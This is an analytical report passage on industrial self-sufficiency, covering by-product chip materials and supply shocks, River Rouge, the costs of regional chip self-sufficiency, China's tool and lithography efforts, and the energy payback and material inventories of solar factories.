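Some chip materials are too thinly spread to justify a mine or plant of their own. Gallium goes into fast radio chips, power chips and lasers, while germanium goes into fibre optics, infrared lenses and some chips. Companies obtain nearly all of both from the waste streams of larger industries. Most figures in the table come from annual summaries by the US Geological Survey (USGS): *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), *Bauxite and Alumina* (Merrill, 2026), *Zinc* (Tolcin, 2026) and *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026). The amounts of natural gas and air are rough estimates.

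| By-product | Main source | World output in 2025 | Material that the main industry handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Bauxite, the ore of aluminium | 900 tons | 440 million tons of bauxite |
| Germanium | Zinc ores and lignite | not published | 13 million tons of mined zinc |
| Helium | Natural gas | 190 million m³ (32,000 tons) | 4 trillion m³ of gas |
| Neon | Air | 0.8 million m³ (720 tons) | more than 50 million tons of air |

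At 2025 prices, producing gallium from bauxite is profitable only if the ore's main product, aluminum, is sold too. Bauxite contains an average of 50 parts per million of gallium, so one kilogram of gallium requires 20 tons of ore even if extraction recovers every gram. At the average import price of $32 per ton, that ore costs $640 before any extraction costs, but the gallium in it was worth $580.

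Alumina refineries already dissolve bauxite in caustic soda, and some of the ore's gallium builds up in the liquid as they reuse it. A recovery plant added to the refinery can capture the gallium with resins and turn it into metal by electrolysis. The 440 million tons of bauxite mined in 2025 contained about 22,000 tons of gallium, of which the world recovered about 4%. With more recovery plants, refineries could therefore supply much more gallium without producing any extra aluminium. AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* describes a recovery plant planned at Alcoa's Wagerup refinery in Australia.

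A high price for a by-product may not keep the mine that supplies it open. A group of zinc mines in Tennessee that also supplied germanium suspended work in November 2023. The mines stayed shut even though the average price of germanium metal rose from $1,392 per kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025 (Tolcin, 2026, *Germanium*).

Helium has the lowest boiling point of any substance, so it remains a gas when a plant cools natural gas into liquefied natural gas (LNG). Algeria's helium plants can collect 50 million cubic metres a year but collected only 11 million in 2025. Algérie360's *Recomposition du marché mondial de l'hélium* attributes the shortfall to the country's LNG plants running at less than 40% of capacity. Some newer helium projects use deposits without hydrocarbons, so helium production depends heavily but not entirely on natural gas.

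A country that wants its own gallium therefore needs an aluminium industry, or has to pay for one. A small self-copying factory that needed ten grams of gallium would have to process 200 kg of average bauxite if it recovered all the gallium, or about five tons at the ratio of world bauxite output to gallium output. The lunar study's extraction ratio is based on the same reasoning. A smaller factory would need less bauxite but just as many processes, so even ten grams of gallium would require digesters, resins and electrolysis cells.

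### Neon and quartz

Four interruptions since 2022 have tested how much chip plants depend on these supplies. The first affected neon, which makes up most of the gas in the krypton fluoride and argon fluoride lasers used for lithography. Companies collect neon at large air-separation plants, many of which supply oxygen to steelworks. Estimates put Ukraine's share of the world's chip-grade neon at around half when Russia invaded in 2022. The main Ukrainian producers stopped work and prices rose several times over, but no major chipmaker reported closing a plant for lack of neon.

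Chipmakers reportedly had enough neon in stock for a few weeks to a few months. They cut their lasers' neon use, and suppliers elsewhere, particularly in China, purified more of it. Jacobs, in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*, says the shortage also led South Korea to pursue local production. Estimated US neon consumption rose from 180 to 190 million litres in 2022, according to Goodin. Only about a third of US neon goes to chips, but the increase suggests the US had no severe shortage. Neon is in the air everywhere, so other countries could replace the lost purification plants without finding a new deposit.

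Spruce Pine was a much weaker test. Hurricane Helene shut down both quartz producers there on 26 September 2024. *Semiconductor's Reliance on North Carolina* (2026), by the investment firm Konvoy, puts their share of the world's high-purity quartz at 70 to 90%. The USGS has no figure for world output to check this estimate against, but it regards the United States as the leading producer.

Helene's flooding tore out more than 30 miles of the region's only railway line, but the plants had only minor damage. Bloomberg's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal* (2024) reported that the stock of finished quartz at Sibelco, the larger producer, was unharmed. Goodin (2025) writes in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* that both companies resumed shipments and returned to full capacity in October. Mining Digital's *Hurricane Helene Blow for US Quartz Mining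 & Chip Supplies* estimates that the large wafer makers had stocks for three to eight months. The interruption was therefore much shorter than the stocks could cover, so nobody had to test whether other quartz would work.

### Gallium and germanium

China makes 99% of the world's low-purity gallium and is the largest producer of germanium. It began requiring export licences for both in August 2023 and banned their export to the United States in December 2024. China suspended the ban in November 2025, and The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 27 January 2027. China's licensing rules and its ban on sales to the US military remain in force, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

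US users held 3,410 kg of gallium at the end of 2024, enough for about two months, so they would have had little protection against a complete cut-off. But estimated US imports rose from 11,000 kg in 2024 to 25,000 kg in 2025, even though the ban covered most of 2025. Reported consumption stayed at about 19,000 kg, so American chipmakers apparently had enough, at a price about 30% higher.

Newly mined gallium from outside China cannot account for all the imports, because Schnebele puts primary production there at only 9,000 kg, two-thirds of it in Russia. The rest must have come from old stocks, recycled factory scrap, or China, either through other countries or directly after the ban ended. Either Chinese gallium got around the ban or stocks covered the gap, so the year does not show that the United States could do without Chinese gallium. Recycling helped only with manufacturing scrap,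 since nobody in the United States recovers gallium from discarded products. Silicon can replace gallium arsenide in some phone amplifiers and solar cells, but there is no substitute for it in many military chips.

The controls had a greater effect on germanium. China's reported exports of the metal fell from 36,656 kg in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,520 kg in the same months of 2025. US imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, but imports of germanium dioxide rose by more than half. Combined imports of the two fell by a quarter, from 32,000 to 24,000 kg. US users also recycle factory scrap and lenses from old military equipment. The USGS publishes no figures for private stocks or recent consumption. Tolcin ranks fibre optics and infrared optics ahead of semiconductors among the uses of germanium, so the controls probably hurt those industries more than chip plants.

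### Helium in 2026

The helium disruption was a demanding test because it lasted months and helium is hard to replace. Chip plants use it to cool wafers, find leaks and carry other gases. On 2 March 2026, QatarEnergy announced that it had stopped LNG production after attacks on its plants (Caixin, *Qatar Helium Shutdown Adds New Risk to Chip Supply Chain*, 2026). Qatar had produced 63 of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, so about a third of the supply disappeared. Some chipmaking countries were far more exposed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, and Jacobs reports that South Korea got almost 65% of its helium from there.

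Liquid helium keeps for only 35 to 40 days in its shipping containers, so most long-term storage is underground. *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru) quotes a Moody's analyst who says that existing caverns hold more than a year of the chip industry's consumption. He also says that chip companies use about a quarter of all helium, about 48 million cubic metres a year. Even without Qatar, the world produced well over twice what chipmakers used, and they could pay more than almost any other buyer. By July, the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

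Recycling also helped. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, writes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses. Neon could replace helium in some uses, but the world's neon output is less than 2% of the chip industry's helium consumption.

Ten weeks after the shutdown, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on chip sales or production. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, expected the disruption to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026. Much of the reassurance came from chipmakers, who want to keep their customers calm, but months without reported closures make it more credible. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (November 2026) cited a chemist who had not heard of any company shutting a plant, though Qatari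 helium was still unavailable. Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, said that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries.

The helium shortage did affect companies that supply the chip industry. A sales manager at VAT, a Swiss maker of semiconductor components, said in March that tight supplies were already affecting production at his company and others (Reuters, *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say*, 2026). These effects would not show up in a count of closed chip plants.

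Chipmakers escaped largely because they could buy from other regions and outbid other users. A fully closed factory could do neither, so it would depend on its own sources, stocks and recycling. At TSMC's recovery rates, recycling alone would not maintain the supply for long. If all deliveries stopped, a plant that recovered 90% of its helium would have about half left after six or seven rounds of use, and one that recovered 80% would reach that point after three.

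## Companies and countries that tried to make everything themselves

Chipmakers got through the recent shortages mostly by buying from others, but some companies and countries have tried to make everything themselves. The most famous company to try was Ford, which began building its River Rouge works outside Detroit in 1918. Freitas and Merkle credit the works with "nearly 100% parts fabrication and assembly closure" in making cars, meaning that it made and assembled nearly all the parts itself.

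### River Rouge

Ford's ships delivered iron ore, limestone and timber from his own mines, quarries and mills in northern Michigan, and coal came from his fields in West Virginia and Kentucky. According to the trade magazine Assembly, the Rouge had a steel mill, a glass factory, a power plant, foundries, machine shops, a paper mill, a leather plant and a textile mill.

Ford's plantations in Brazil never supplied more than a small part of the rubber it needed, although Freitas and Merkle also say the rubber came straight from them. Ford received one million hectares of land there in July 1927, according to *Ford Rubber Plantations in Brazil*, by the museum The Henry Ford. A rubber tree takes about six years to yield latex, so trees planted there could not have supplied any before about 1934. Leaf disease then spread through the plantations. They failed, and Ford disposed of them in 1945, according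 to the museum's *Belterra Rubber Plantation, Brazil, 1935*. Ford lost $20 million on them, according to Mental Floss' *Fordlandia*. Ford also bought tyres from Firestone and car bodies from Briggs, another Detroit company.

The claim of nearly 100% may still be fair by mass. If a car weighed 1,000 kg and contained 30 kg of rubber, Ford could have bought all the rubber and still made 97% of the car. But a car without tyres is useless, so rubber was a vitamin part.

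A bigger problem is that the figure covers the cars but not the factory that made them. For full closure, the Rouge would have had to build a second Rouge, including its blast furnaces, presses, lathes, turbines, cranes and locomotives.

The Rouge might have done quite well even on this test if measured by mass. Its cement plant, steel mill and glass factory could have supplied much of the material for new buildings, and its foundries could have cast heavy machine frames. It would have done worse if measured by the share of different kinds of parts it could make, because Ford, like other carmakers, bought most of its machine tools from specialist companies. Its engineers did design some special machines, and its workshops rebuilt others.

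A country's chip industry can depend on imports at several layers. The country may make the chips it uses but import the machines that make them, or build the machines but import their lenses, pumps and lasers. Most published figures cover only one of these layers.

### The price of self-sufficient regions

The best-known cost estimate comes from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers. In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), BCG and SIA imagine that every major region of the world has its own companies in every layer of the industry, with enough capacity for all the chips in the electronic devices that people there bought in 2019. They estimate these costs for the world as a whole:

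| Layer | Upfront cost ($ billion) | Extra cost per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Design software and reusable circuit designs | 10–30 | 3–10 |
| Chip design | 30–95 | 10–35 |
| Chipmaking equipment | 90–275 | 20–60 |
| Materials | 15–40 | 5–10 |
| Chip plants and packaging | 755–785 | 7–10 |
| Total | 900–1,225 | 45–125 |

The United States would need $350–420 billion upfront, and China $175–250 billion. The low figures assume one company per region in each activity, and the high ones assume three. Having three companies instead of one barely changes the cost of chip plants, because the region needs the same capacity either way. It roughly triples the cost of equipment, because each new company has to pay for its own research, which the estimate assumes would take 5 to 15 years before the first sale.

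BCG and SIA expect chip prices to rise by 35 to 65%. Their figures imply chip sales of about $430 billion in 2019, so the extra annual costs alone would raise prices by only 11 to 29%. Their estimate must therefore also include paying back the upfront cost. Spreading that cost over ten years gives a rise of 32 to 58%, reasonably close to their estimate.

The estimate is probably too low for anything like full closure. It leaves out company failures and growth in demand after 2019, and it assumes new companies would be as efficient as today's global ones. The equipment costs are mainly for research by new toolmakers, with no separate line for those toolmakers' suppliers, although ASML alone has thousands. BCG and SIA themselves call full self-sufficiency more a theoretical concept than an attainable goal.

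They also had an interest in that conclusion. American chipmakers sell to the whole world and would lose customers if every region supplied itself. The paper also recommends $20–50 billion in US government incentives for new plants. It compares building two or three advanced plants, at about $63 billion over ten years, with building enough to cover all US demand in 2030, at about $1.4 trillion. The $1.4 trillion is much higher than the $350–420 billion above because it includes ten years of running costs and assumes a larger market. The comparison makes the subsidies look cheap, but nothing in the breakdown suggests that anyone inflated the numbers.

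Later estimates have not replaced this one. SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) repeats the range but wrongly states that prices are 35 to 65% lower than they would be with local supply chains. If local supply chains would raise prices by 35 to 65%, today's prices are only 26 to 39% lower.

Replacing US imports of key strategic goods would cost about as much as two years of the defence budget, according to a study by the consultancy McKinsey reported in Axios' *What it would take to rebuild U.S. manufacturing might* (2026). The estimate excludes the cost of training workers and supplying the new factories with infrastructure and energy. McKinsey found American capacity particularly short in advanced electronics, such as AI servers, and in key chemicals.

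### China's targets and results

China is the largest current test of whether a country can make its own chips, because US-led export controls prevent it from buying the best chipmaking machines. In 2015 its government set a target of 40% self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025), the American think tank ITIF expected China to reach only about 30% by the end of 2025. China now aims for 80% by 2030, according to E-International Relations' *Beyond Nanometers*.

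The results for chipmaking equipment are better. Lee (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, cites a Chinese research company's figures showing that domestic tools made up about 23% of Chinese chipmakers' spending on new equipment in 2025. Their share of the tools installed in Chinese chipmakers' plants rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. CNews' *Китай резко ускорил импортозамещение «железа» для выпуска чипов* (2026) reports the same rise, citing China's semiconductor industry association, and adds that the target for 2025 was 30%.

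The 35% is hard to believe as a share of all installed tools. Suppose half of the tools Chinese plants installed in 2025 were domestic and the plants scrapped nothing. To raise the domestic share from 25% to 35%, the total number of tools would have had to grow by two-thirds in one year. Even if every new tool had been domestic, the total would have had to grow by 15%. The figure may cover only newly installed tools, which would leave out the older machines that the plants still rely on.

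The domestic share also varies widely by type of machine. CNews reports that it exceeds 40% in etching and thin-film deposition but reaches only 25% in measurement and 18% in lithography. Even 18% seems high, because *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world lithography market in 2025 at 0.2%, compared with 10.2% for etching and cleaning tools and 9.8% for deposition tools. If China bought a third of the world's lithography machines by value, and Chinese makers sold only at home, 0.2% of the world market would be about 0.6% of the Chinese one. The 18% is presumably a share of the number of machines rather than their value, and includes cheap ones for older chips.

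China requires new chip production lines to use at least 50% domestic equipment and offers chipmakers subsidies of up to 15% for buying it, according to VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc vượt mục tiêu tự chủ thiết bị bán dẫn*. The memory maker YMTC is aiming for 70% but still depends on foreign tools for its advanced chips, as Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*. Bernstein Research forecasts that domestic companies' share of the Chinese equipment market will rise from 28% in 2026 to 52% in 2028, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. That would be an average increase of 12 percentage points a year, more than twice the 5-point increase expected from 2025 to 2026.

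Figures for materials are less complete. ECNS's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports "significant progress" in photoresist. Its main example is a company that sold just over 10 million yuan ($1.44 million) of resist for argon fluoride lithography in 2024. This shows that a Chinese company can make and sell the material, a step towards qualitative closure, but the quantity is tiny for such a large chip industry.

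### China's lithography machines

Lithography is the hardest gap to close. In July 2026, Li reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China had begun producing immersion machines, which print through water with an argon fluoride laser. Killian (2026) is more cautious in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, attributing the claim to a report.

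James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts China's planned output at five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML. Even if the machines work well, China would still be far from making enough of them to meet its own needs.

China's EUV programme is at a much earlier stage. *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, by Jacobs, summarises a Reuters investigation based on people familiar with the project. A team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in early 2025. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made any working chips. James still described it that way in August 2026. The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

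The prototype also depends on foreign parts. The engineers took components from second-hand ASML machines, and the wider project uses parts from old Nikon and Canon machines. This is a sensible way to learn how such a machine works, but a factory cannot rely on auctions to supply a production line. Mirrors are another obstacle. A research institute in Changchun has reportedly integrated EUV light into a working optical system, but its optics are still less accurate than those of ZEISS.

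The Chinese start-up Langdao Silex displayed a separate EUV light source in autumn 2026, without switching it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company claims an output of more than 15 watts and expects to take another three to five years to commercialise it. ASML was using 250-watt sources in mass production by 2018 or 2019. The real gap is probably larger, because the start-up seems to measure power at the plasma, before some of the light is lost at the collector mirror.

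In The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, said China could manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to have a machine for high-volume production within the next decade. He may be too pessimistic, since ASML's chief executive had also said in 2025 that China would need "many, many years", apparently without knowing about the prototype. But making EUV light is only one step towards a machine that can print chips continuously.

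### Why self-sufficiency rates disagree

Estimates of the share of its own chips that China makes vary widely, partly because they are calculated from different quantities. BCG and SIA estimate that factories in China received about 35% of the world's chips in 2019, but that devices sold to users in China contained only 24%. The difference was exported inside phones and computers.

Who owns the plants also matters, because Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all make chips in China. Suppose that plants in China make 12% of the world's chips by value, and that foreign companies own the plants that make 5 of those 12 points. Both numbers are invented. Four different rates are then correct:

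| Chips that count as domestic | Share of chips that factories in China receive | Share of chips in devices sold in China |
|---|---|---|
| From all plants in China | 34% | 50% |
| From Chinese-owned plants only | 20% | 29% |

Whether to count foreign-owned plants in China's chip output depends on the purpose. It makes sense to include them when estimating how many chips plants in China would still produce if shipping stopped, but to leave them out if the worry is that foreign companies might withdraw their engineers and spare parts.

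Measuring self-sufficiency by the number of chips instead of their value can change the result even more. A country that made 90 of every 100 chips it used, at 50 cents each, and imported ten advanced chips at $100 each would be 90% self-sufficient by number but only about 4% by value. The same effect probably explains part of the gap between the 23% and 35% figures for Chinese equipment. If both figures described the same set of tools, the average Chinese tool would cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one.

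An average over old and new chips can also mislead. CNews reports that Naura, China's largest toolmaker, supplies more than 60% of certain furnaces on the lines where SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, produces 28 nm chips. These chips are useful for cars and household appliances, but the figure doesn't cover plants making the most advanced processors. Even a line with 95% domestic equipment can't produce chips without a lithography machine.

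Finally, a domestic machine can contain imported parts. If Chinese tools account for 23% of spending and 30% of their value comes from abroad, only about 16% of the spending pays for domestic work and components. A count of whole machines would treat the Shenzhen EUV prototype as Chinese even though it contains second-hand ASML parts. Langdao Silex claims that 90% of its light source's components are domestic, but it has not said whether it measured this by number, value or something else, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. The remaining 10% could be simple parts such as screws or parts that nobody in China can make.

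### The United States, Europe and Japan

American figures are similarly ambiguous. *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) reports on an SIA study of the roughly $27 billion that the US chip industry spends each year on equipment and materials. Companies from the United States, Europe and Japan supply 95% of these inputs by value, but factories in those regions produce only 68%. More than 5% come from China, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). The 68% combines all three regions, so it is little guide to how much the United States could supply alone.

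Cheap materials are one of the American chip industry's weak points. McKinsey's *Creating a thriving chemical semiconductor supply chain in America* estimates that raw materials account for less than 5% of a chip plant's costs, but that about 60% of the materials and chemicals lack enough domestic supply for the industry to expand. BCG and SIA give the example of C₄F₆, a gas for etching memory chips, which had world sales of only about $250 million in 2019. Losing one of the three largest producers would have removed $60–100 million worth of gas and cost makers of flash memory $10–18 billion in sales.

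The United States also depends on Taiwan for the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes about 90% of them, and neither subsidies nor tariff threats have persuaded American technology companies to move most of their orders (Mickle, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*). Mickle cites a confidential 2022 industry study that estimated losing Taiwan's chips would reduce US economic output by 11%. BCG and SIA estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chip plants elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion.

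Europe builds the most advanced lithography machines but cannot build them alone. BCG and SIA reported in 2021 that 32% of the suppliers for ASML's EUV machines were in the Netherlands, 14% were in the rest of Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and the others were in North America and Asia. Japanese companies at the time supplied about 90% of the world's photoresist and more than 90% of the equipment for applying and developing it, but Japan had no plants for chips below 10 nm in 2019.

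Domestic equipment also has a modest share in South Korea, one of the two countries that did have such plants. Lee puts it at around 20% of installed tools, compared with the 35% reported for China. South Korea has less need to build its own machines because ASML is allowed to sell it the best ones.

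## Power plants and solar panel factories

All the machines described so far run on electricity, and the equipment that generates it comes from other factories. Generating enough energy is a different problem from making the generating equipment. A farmer with a windmill may have more power than he can use, but he has to buy a new gearbox when the old one breaks. A self-copying factory whose power plant meets its needs has energy closure for as long as the plant lasts, but it has matter closure only if it can also make the plant's replacement.

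### Payback and return

Energy payback time is how long a power plant takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. Energy return on investment is the energy it produces over its whole life, divided by the energy it took to build. If output stays constant:

energy return = lifetime ÷ payback time

If a solar panel generates as much energy in one year as was used to make it, and lasts thirty years at constant output, it produces thirty times that energy over its life. If its output falls each year by 0.7% of the original level, a common assumption, it produces about 27 times that energy.

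Suppose the owner uses half of the output to make more panels. The energy supply then allows this growth:

growth per year = share of output reinvested ÷ payback time = 0.5 ÷ 1 = 50%

At that rate, 1,000 panels become 1,500 after one year and about 57,700 after ten. Retirements hardly matter during such rapid growth, because the panels that wear out were built when there were very few. Once growth stops, replacing a thirtieth of the panels each year takes 3.3% of the total output.

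An energy payback time of about one year is realistic for solar power. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) estimates that a system takes about that long, depending on the location, to generate the energy used to make it. Over an assumed life of about 20 years, it would generate about 20 times that energy. The 2025 edition (Fraunhofer ISE, 2025) gives payback times of 0.9 years in southern Europe and 1.1 years in the north for European-made systems. Its maps use calculations from 2020 to 2022 for panels that turn 19.9% of sunlight into electricity. Typical new panels reach about 23%, so current payback times may be somewhat shorter.

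Energy payback times vary more across the world. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reported 0.44 years in India and 1.42 in Canada for the same Chinese-made panel. Sunshine explains only part of the difference. Payback also depends on the local grid, because analysts usually count primary energy, which is the energy in fuel before a power station turns it into electricity. Stucki, Götz and colleagues (2024) define payback this way in *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems*, counting only non-renewable energy. A panel has a shorter payback time where it replaces inefficient power stations, because each unit of electricity it generates saves more primary energy.

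This convention understates the payback time for a factory that has no fuel. As an invented example, suppose making a panel takes 21 kWh of electricity and 40 kWh of heat from burning gas, and the panel produces 35 kWh a year. If power stations turn 35% of their fuel into electricity, making the panel takes 100 kWh of primary energy (21 ÷ 0.35 + 40) and the panel saves 100 kWh a year (35 ÷ 0.35), so its payback time is one year. A factory that runs only on solar power has to produce the heat with electricity too. It uses 61 kWh per panel, which the panel takes 1.7 years to generate. If half the output is reinvested, growth falls from 50% to 29% a year. The same correction applies to any factory that replaces fuel with its own electricity.

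### Limits that come before energy

Fraunhofer ISE puts the world's solar capacity at about 2,157 GW at the end of 2024, and Wambach and Libby (2026), in *Advances in Photovoltaic Module Recycling*, put it at about 2,800 GW in 2025. Capacity therefore grew 30% in a year. With an energy payback time of one year, building the new capacity took about 30% as much energy as the existing panels produced annually.

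Demand, building sites and grid connections, rather than energy, seem to have limited growth to 30%. Fraunhofer ISE reports that manufacturers made 703 GW of panels in 2024, about 100 GW more than customers installed, while prices fell.

A self-copying factory's growth would more likely be limited by the time it takes to copy its own equipment than by its power supply. If it needs five years to make a second set of furnaces, saws and coating machines, it can grow by only 15% a year, however much power it has.

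Materials would be another limit. A panel contains about 2.3 g of silver per square metre, or 10 mg per watt, so 703 GW of panels take about 7,000 tons. The world mines roughly 25,000 tons a year. If panel production grew by 50% a year and each panel used as much silver as now, the industry would need more than all of that in the fourth year. Manufacturers can use less silver or replace it with copper, but then they have to change their manufacturing process.

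### The Solarex breeder

Solarex, an American company founded in 1973, built a solar panel factory with a solar roof. Clean Energy Authority's *BP Solar to close iconic solar-powered building, refocus solar efforts* says the 1981 building in Frederick, Maryland, covered 120,000 square feet (11,100 m²) and had what was then the world's largest solar array. Energy Central's *Solar Re-onshoring* gives the array's peak power as 200 kW. Solarex called the plant a solar breeder, after breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use.

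The factory cast purified silicon into blocks, sawed the blocks into wafers, and made the wafers into cells and panels. It did not purify its own silicon, and, like other panel makers, it would have bought its glass, plastics, silver paste, chemicals and most of its machines.

The solar roof is unlikely to have powered the whole factory. At the average American yield of about 1,500 kWh per kilowatt, it would have produced 300,000 kWh a year, or 27 kWh per square metre of floor. Office buildings commonly use several times that.

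Such a claim depends heavily on which production steps it counts. Stucki (2026), in *IEA-PVPS Task 12 Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems*, reports that turning wafers into one square metre of cells takes 16.6 kWh of electricity. At that rate, a roof like Solarex's could power the production of 18,000 m² of cells a year, enough for 4.2 MW of panels, or 21 times its own capacity. If it had to supply the energy for the whole supply chain, it could support only 200 kW of new panels a year, assuming panels take one year to generate the energy used to make them. A cell factory can therefore run entirely on solar power from its roof while its suppliers use about 95% of the energy that goes into the panels.

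BP, which later took over Solarex, stopped making panels in Frederick and eventually closed the building.

### Breeding panels in the desert

Later proposals moved the breeder to places with more sun and sand. In 2009 the Japanese researcher Hideomi Koinuma proposed the Sahara Solar Breeder, and Japanese and Algerian universities then worked on it together. Factories would make silicon from desert sand, and solar plants would power the construction of more factories. The goal was to supply half of the world's electricity by 2050.

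The breeder would need carbon as well as sand and sunlight. Turning quartz into crude silicon takes at least 24 kg of carbon for every 28 kg of silicon. Fraunhofer ISE estimates that a megawatt of panels requires 3,150 kg of crude silicon, so each megawatt takes at least 2.7 tons of carbon. The breeder would have to bring in coal or charcoal, or extract carbon from the air.

Water is a more obvious problem. Stucki's inventory includes 121 kg of water per square metre of cells, or about 520 tons per megawatt. It assumes that 90% of this leaves the plant as waste water, so a desert factory could recycle most of it with extra equipment. Much desert sand is also coated with iron oxide, which the factory would have to remove before making silicon or clear glass.

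### From quartz to panel

Today's chain has five main steps. The shares are for silicon panels and come from *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (2026), a report by the International Energy Agency's solar power programme.

| Product | How factories make it | China's share of world output, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Crude silicon | An arc furnace removes the oxygen from quartz, leaving silicon about 98–99% pure | not given |
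| Polysilicon | Silicon from purified gas settles on rods at 1,050–1,150 °C | 93% |
| Ingot and wafer | A puller grows a crystal, and diamond wire slices it | 96.5% (wafers) |
| Cell | Acids, hot gases and printed metal paste turn the wafer into a working device | 90.3% |
| Panel | A laminator seals connected cells between glass and plastic | 86.1% |

Fraunhofer ISE puts China's share of panels at about 80%, lower than the IEA PVPS figure. The IEA PVPS figure leaves out thin-film panels, but these are about 2% of world production, too little to explain the gap.

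In the solar supply chain, other countries depend on China most for wafers. In 2024 they made 9.7% of the world's solar cells but only 3.5% of its wafers. Even if they had used all of their own wafers, they would have had to get about 64% of what they needed from China. A country can therefore have its own cell factory and still need imported wafers. China is much more self-sufficient in solar than in chips, because Chinese companies also build most of the machines used in the solar supply chain.

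Solar cells tolerate more impurities than chips, and their features are large enough to screen-print, so making them requires nothing like an EUV machine. Some of the inputs are still demanding. Wafers are typically 110 to 150 micrometres thick, and cutting each one turns another 50 micrometres of silicon into dust, which is 28% of the sliced silicon for a 130-micrometre wafer. The dust is usually too dirty to reuse, but factories can melt down the offcuts from squaring the ingots. According to pv magazine's *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments* (2026), the share of this recycled silicon in new ingots has clearly increased. The saw also uses up wire, which usually has a steel core and a coating of nickel and diamond, so a closed factory would have to make diamonds.

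These are the approximate amounts for one megawatt of framed panels with glass on both sides, calculated from the inventories of IEA PVPS and Stucki:

| Material | Tons per megawatt |
|---|---|
| **In the finished panels** | |
| Glass | 42 |
| Plastics and silicone | 5.4 |
| Frames | 4.6 |
| Silicon | 1.3 |
| Copper | 0.6 |
| Silver | 0.01 |
| **Used in making the cells** | |
| Water | 520 |
| Liquid nitrogen | 3.1 |
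| Hydrogen peroxide | 1.6 |
| Hydrofluoric acid | 1.0 |

A factory that made everything except the silver would have a closure of 99.98% for its panels, but without silver the cells would have no contacts to carry the current. The process also uses almost as much hydrofluoric acid as there is silicon in the cells. Stucki lists about 20 materials for making cells, not counting packaging. The glass provides strength and keeps out moisture, but it is heavy. A canopy of these panels over the 1980 lunar seed would weigh about 140 tons, more than the seed. The NASA team had allowed 22 tons for the canopy.

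The inventories are less reliable for factory equipment than for materials. Stucki's cell inventory includes a share of the factory building, which contains a generic "metal working machine", and gives this entry an uncertainty factor of 3, compared with 1.07 for most materials. The equipment probably adds little to the payback time because it is spread over millions of panels. But an industry that makes all of its own inputs would have to make every machine, however many panels each one produces.

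Thin-film panels made of cadmium telluride take fewer steps to make than silicon panels, because a machine deposits the semiconductor directly on glass. This layer is only about 0.1% of the panel's mass. But cadmium comes mainly from zinc production and tellurium from copper production, so the factory depends on both industries.

A power plant also needs mounting frames, cables and inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to the grid's alternating current. In Stucki's analysis of a rooftop system, the panels account for only 12.4 of the 19.7 grams of greenhouse gas emissions per kilowatt-hour. Inverters contain power transistors and control chips, and the analysis assumes that they last 15 years, half as long as the panels. A solar factory that made everything else itself would therefore have to import these transistors and chips twice for every generation of panels. It could do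 without some inverters by running its heaters and electrolysis cells on direct current.

### Turbines, transformers and batteries

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air, and the hot gas drives rows of blades. Efficiency rises with temperature, so modern turbines run with gas hotter than the melting point of the blades. Air flows through narrow channels inside each blade to cool it, and a ceramic coating protects the surface. The metal must also resist slow stretching, which happens partly along the boundaries between its crystals. Foundries therefore cast the most heavily stressed blades as single crystals. They pour a nickel alloy into a ceramic mould in a vacuum, then slowly draw the mould out of the furnace so the metal solidifies from the bottom up. A narrow spiral channel near the base of the mould lets only one crystal grow through.

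The rotor is difficult to make because of its size. A press has to shape a very large block of hot steel without leaving flaws that could grow into cracks, and only a few companies have suitable presses.

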